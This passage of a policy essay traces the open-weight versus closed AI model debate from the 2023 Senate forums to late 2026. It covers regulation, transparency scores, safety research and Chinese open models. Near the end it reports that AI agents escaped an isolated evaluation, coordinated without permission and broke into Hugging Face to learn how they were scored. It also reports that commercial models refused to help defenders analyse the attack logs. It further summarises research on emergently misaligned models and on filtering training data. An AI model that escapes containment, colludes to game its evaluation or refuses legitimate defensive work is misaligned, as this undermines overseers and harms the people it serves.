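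Jalonick and O'Brien's anonymous source also described broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems. This is one person's impression, but it fits what several of the companies had already said publicly. Altman had told the Senate in May that independent audits were very important, and OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test GPT-4 before release. Microsoft (2023) had promised in July to have outside experts test any highly capable new models it trained itself, and to give more academics access to its models.

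Outside assessment lets a closed lab gain some trust without releasing its weights. The lab can give a few testers access on its own terms and then cite their findings. For supporters of open models, outside assessment would subject closed systems to some of the scrutiny that open ones already get. Delangue had asked in June for more public funding for evaluation. Outside assessment would also have given Meta a better answer to Harris, because someone outside the company would already have checked Llama 2.

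Open and closed models need different assessments, though. Testers can examine a closed service in the form customers use and test it again after each update. The important test of an open model has to happen before release, and it has to include a version without the safeguards, because somebody will remove them.

At the May hearing, Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, proposed giving independent scientists access to models before a wide release, as in a clinical trial. A drug that fails its trials doesn't normally go on sale, but the forum did not settle whether a failed assessment should stop an AI release. The leading labs still disagreed about this in 2026. That year Anthropic proposed letting government block a model that fails, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance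 of Frontier AI*.

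## What happened to the case for openness, 2023 to 2026

Schumer cautiously endorsed open models before the forums ended. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023), delivered at the eighth forum on 6 December, he said that competition in the open-source community could help improve safety controls, "but only if leading model developers pursue a more modular and open approach". Meeting that condition was up to the closed labs, and three years later OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still keep their best models closed.

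### Federal policy from the forums to the Action Plan

Schumer and his three co-hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap for AI legislation in May 2024. They asked Senate committees to study the policy consequences of different ways of releasing a model, from closed to fully open source, but did not resolve the disagreement at the first forum.

The senators did back several things that Delangue had asked the House for. They wanted Congress to fund testing and evaluation at NIST and to authorise the National AI Research Resource. They also wrote that opaque AI systems may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. But more than 150 experts took part in the forums, and many other people had asked for the same things, so the overlap doesn't show that Delangue persuaded the senators.

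President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to examine models with widely available weights. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy. Hugging Face sent the agency a response in March 2024. In July the NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in which it advised against restricting open weights for the time being.

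The NTIA based its reasoning on marginal risk, the idea behind Zuckerberg's answer to Harris. It compared open models with closed ones and with existing technology, and concluded that the evidence was too thin to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It wanted the government to collect evidence, watch for warning signs and be ready to act. This was sensible given what anyone knew in 2024, but a government that waits for evidence of harm can only restrict models released afterwards.

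President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Hugging Face sent its views on a replacement strategy in March. That July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), with a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. The plan argued that open models free start-ups from depending on a closed provider, suit organisations with sensitive data and help academic research. It left the choice between open and closed release to the developer.

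Delangue had made similar arguments in 2023. In its plan, the White House also argued that open models could become global standards, so it mattered that they were American. Zuckerberg had said much the same at the forum. Six months before the plan, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a strong open-weight model, and this probably did more to persuade Washington than anything the guests said to senators.

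### Washington's position in late 2026

Federal policy has since become less clear. On 20 July 2026, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. Two weeks later, an interviewer asked Delangue about a narrower ban, on using Chinese models in the United States. According to excerpts that CRI Online (国际在线, 2026) published in Chinese, he firmly opposed it, saying it would weaken the people defending computer networks.

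The administration then seemed to move the other way. On 5 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that a planned voluntary review of advanced models would exclude open ones. Two weeks later, the White House listed 15 technologies critical to national security. Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the list left out open-weight AI. The omission is not a restriction, but it fits awkwardly with the Action Plan's enthusiasm.

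By mid-October the administration still had not published its review framework, so outsiders couldn't check whether the exemption for open models had survived. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the framework a de facto licensing system and wrote that it was unclear which models it covered. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing benefits such as lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The appeal suggests the group thought that access was at risk.

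If the exemption holds, it reverses the worry of 2023, when licensing looked likely to hurt open developers most. The most obvious justification is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones, but that works only while the gap is large enough to matter. An open model that reached a dangerous level of capability a few months after a closed one would still be exempt from the review. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls could still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at certain points.

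### Do open-weight developers disclose more?

Delangue's case for transparency in 2023 relied on the Stanford scores, in which the open projects did better on average. Some of the same researchers have since run a larger exercise, scoring companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, computing power, testing and the use of their models. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, although the researchers had changed some of the questions.

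IBM scored highest, with 95 points, and AI21 Labs scored 66. Both release weights. But the developers of the most widely used open-weight models told the public less about them than two of the leading closed labs did about theirs. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26, while Anthropic scored 46 and Google 41 without releasing the weights of their main models.

The comparison is slightly unfair to them because some of the questions are about how people use a model, which a company often can't know once its model is running on other people's computers. That doesn't explain silence about training data, one of the areas where the researchers found companies most secretive. Meta scored 60 points in the 2024 edition, so its disclosure seems to have fallen sharply even as it kept releasing weights.

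These results count against the loose version of Delangue's argument, that open models are transparent. They are more favorable to his request to Congress for detailed documentation.

### What researchers did with open weights

His claim about safety research has held up better. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues took models that normally behaved well and trained them further on code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, which the team could retrain through a service OpenAI sells.

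So outsiders could discover the problem in a closed model, but to look for its cause, Soligo, Turner and colleagues used an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The team retrained the model on bad advice, then compared its average activations when it gave harmful answers with those when it gave acceptable ones. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction in the activations. When they removed that direction while the model was running, it gave far fewer harmful answers. This also worked on versions of the model retrained on different bad data.

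Customers of an ordinary closed service can't do that, because they can't see or change the activations. OpenAI's own staff can, and they published a similar study of GPT-4o, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Open weights let people outside the company do this kind of research and check one another's work, though the research can happen without them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used their access to study the main objection to open models, that users can remove the safeguards. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), they filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data so that the model never learned it. They then tried to teach the model this material, using up to 300 million tokens of text on biological threats. The filtered model resisted this training much better than models whose developers had added safeguards at the end of training, and filtering did not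 measurably reduce its other abilities. However, the model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt or through a search tool.

Filtering training data from the start is a better answer to Harris than the one Zuckerberg gave in 2023, because it makes a safeguard much harder to remove, at least for specialised knowledge in a fairly small model.

### Who makes the leading open models

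When Delangue warned about power concentrated in a few hands, most people in Washington assumed those hands would be American, and Meta was the obvious counterweight. The leading open-weight models now come from China. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

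In August, Delangue told CNBC that Chinese models had made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, the largest share of any country (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*). He said China was "clearly dominating on open models" and that he wouldn't be surprised if it began to dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. He blamed American labs for "building in silos" while Chinese labs build on each other's published work.

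Downloads measure popularity and are weak evidence of which models are most capable, since developers often choose a model because it is free and small enough to run. In early December 2026, the strongest public models were still closed and American. The best open models trailed by some months, roughly in line with the average gap of three months that the research group Epoch AI had estimated in October 2025. His explanation also suits a company that hosts open models, as Stan pointed out.

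The American alternatives are behind. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December and pitched it as a substitute for Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests (The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026).

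Open weights have done part of what Delangue hoped. Universities and small companies can study and adapt models not far behind the best, which gives them some independence from OpenAI and Google. But almost none of them could train such a model, so they depend on a few large companies to keep giving models away. Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

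Hugging Face's own sale raises the same problem. When Huang announced that Nvidia would buy the company, he counted more than 18 million users and 3 million models on its site and argued that open weights help spread leadership in AI across many institutions. The deal should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, will then own the main site for sharing open models. It has a good commercial reason to keep the site open, since demand for chips grows as more people run models. Still, Delangue argued in 2023 that society shouldn't have to rely on a few companies meaning well, and users who trust Huang's promise will be relying on Nvidia's good intentions.

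### Misuse

The evidence about the misuse of open models is now better than a begging letter written by LLaMA. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models.

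This finding supports critics of openness by confirming that criminals use open models for real attacks, which in 2023 was mostly a prediction. It also supports Delangue's reply that people misuse closed systems too, although closed providers can shut down the resold accounts they find.

The agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. This limits the marginal risk but does not remove it, because if an attack costs a tenth as much, criminals can try it on ten times as many targets, some of which will have poor security. The agency did not estimate how many attacks would have happened without open models, which is the number a regulator would most want.

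Moonshot tried to reduce the danger in advance by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

Moonshot deserves credit for giving up some performance and publishing the numbers, but the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model. Filtering seems to have worked better for O'Brien and colleagues, perhaps because dangerous biology depends on specialised facts that a developer can leave out. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, and no company will remove that from a model it wants programmers to use. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so a buyer or a criminal can also train some of the missing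 material back in.

Delangue has sometimes been dismissive about the dangers of AI. In June 2026, when asked about government scrutiny of Anthropic's Mythos model, he told Bloomberg that the label "too dangerous" may be good marketing for a frontier AI company. AI agents broke into Hugging Face a few weeks later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had given a large group of agents a cybersecurity challenge in an environment that was meant to be isolated, but the agents got out. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated with one another without permission and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the challenge. They reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they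 had tampered with the models it hosts for the public.

"We defended ourselves with an open model," Delangue told CBS in August, adding that closed services would not have worked because of their guardrails, the filters that block dangerous requests. The best source for this is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, before the company knew that the agents came from OpenAI. Its staff wrote that they first gave the attack records to leading models through commercial services, which blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), on their own computers. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company.

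That confirms the core of his account, but "defended" slightly overstates what GLM-5.2 did. The company's monitoring system had already detected the intrusion with the help of language models that the staff didn't name. The staff then used GLM-5.2 to work out what the attackers had done. They needed this to know which credentials to replace, but it isn't the same as stopping the attack. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) also credited GLM-5.2 with the detection, which goes beyond what the company wrote.

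Some details also changed later. Delangue said the team had used an Nvidia-adapted version of the model. According to Bao's (鲍奕龙, 2026) summary for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, Delangue's co-founder Thomas Wolf wrote in the Financial Times in September that the tool that failed was a commercial security product built on Anthropic's Claude Code. The July disclosure had referred to several models and providers, so it isn't clear how many services refused.

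Supporters of open models drew large conclusions from the incident. DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI courses, published a letter, *When guardrails go wrong*, that presented the incident as the reverse of what closed labs say about safety. A closed model had caused the attack, other closed models had refused to help, and an open model had done the work. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) described fears that American guardrails would push customers towards Chinese models.

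One case is enough to show that guardrails can lock out a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that a model on the defender's own computers avoids this. It also shows that keeping weights private does not guarantee control, since OpenAI lost control of agents it was running itself. It can't show how often defenders get locked out, or whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The lack of guardrails that helped Hugging Face's staff would also help a criminal who downloaded GLM-5.2. There are also other ways to prevent lockouts, such as closed providers verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them.

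Hugging Face's staff were more careful than some of their admirers, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." They advised companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. In September Wolf announced a new team, Open Alignment, to work on the safety of open models, and called for a hundred times more transparency and research investment in the field.
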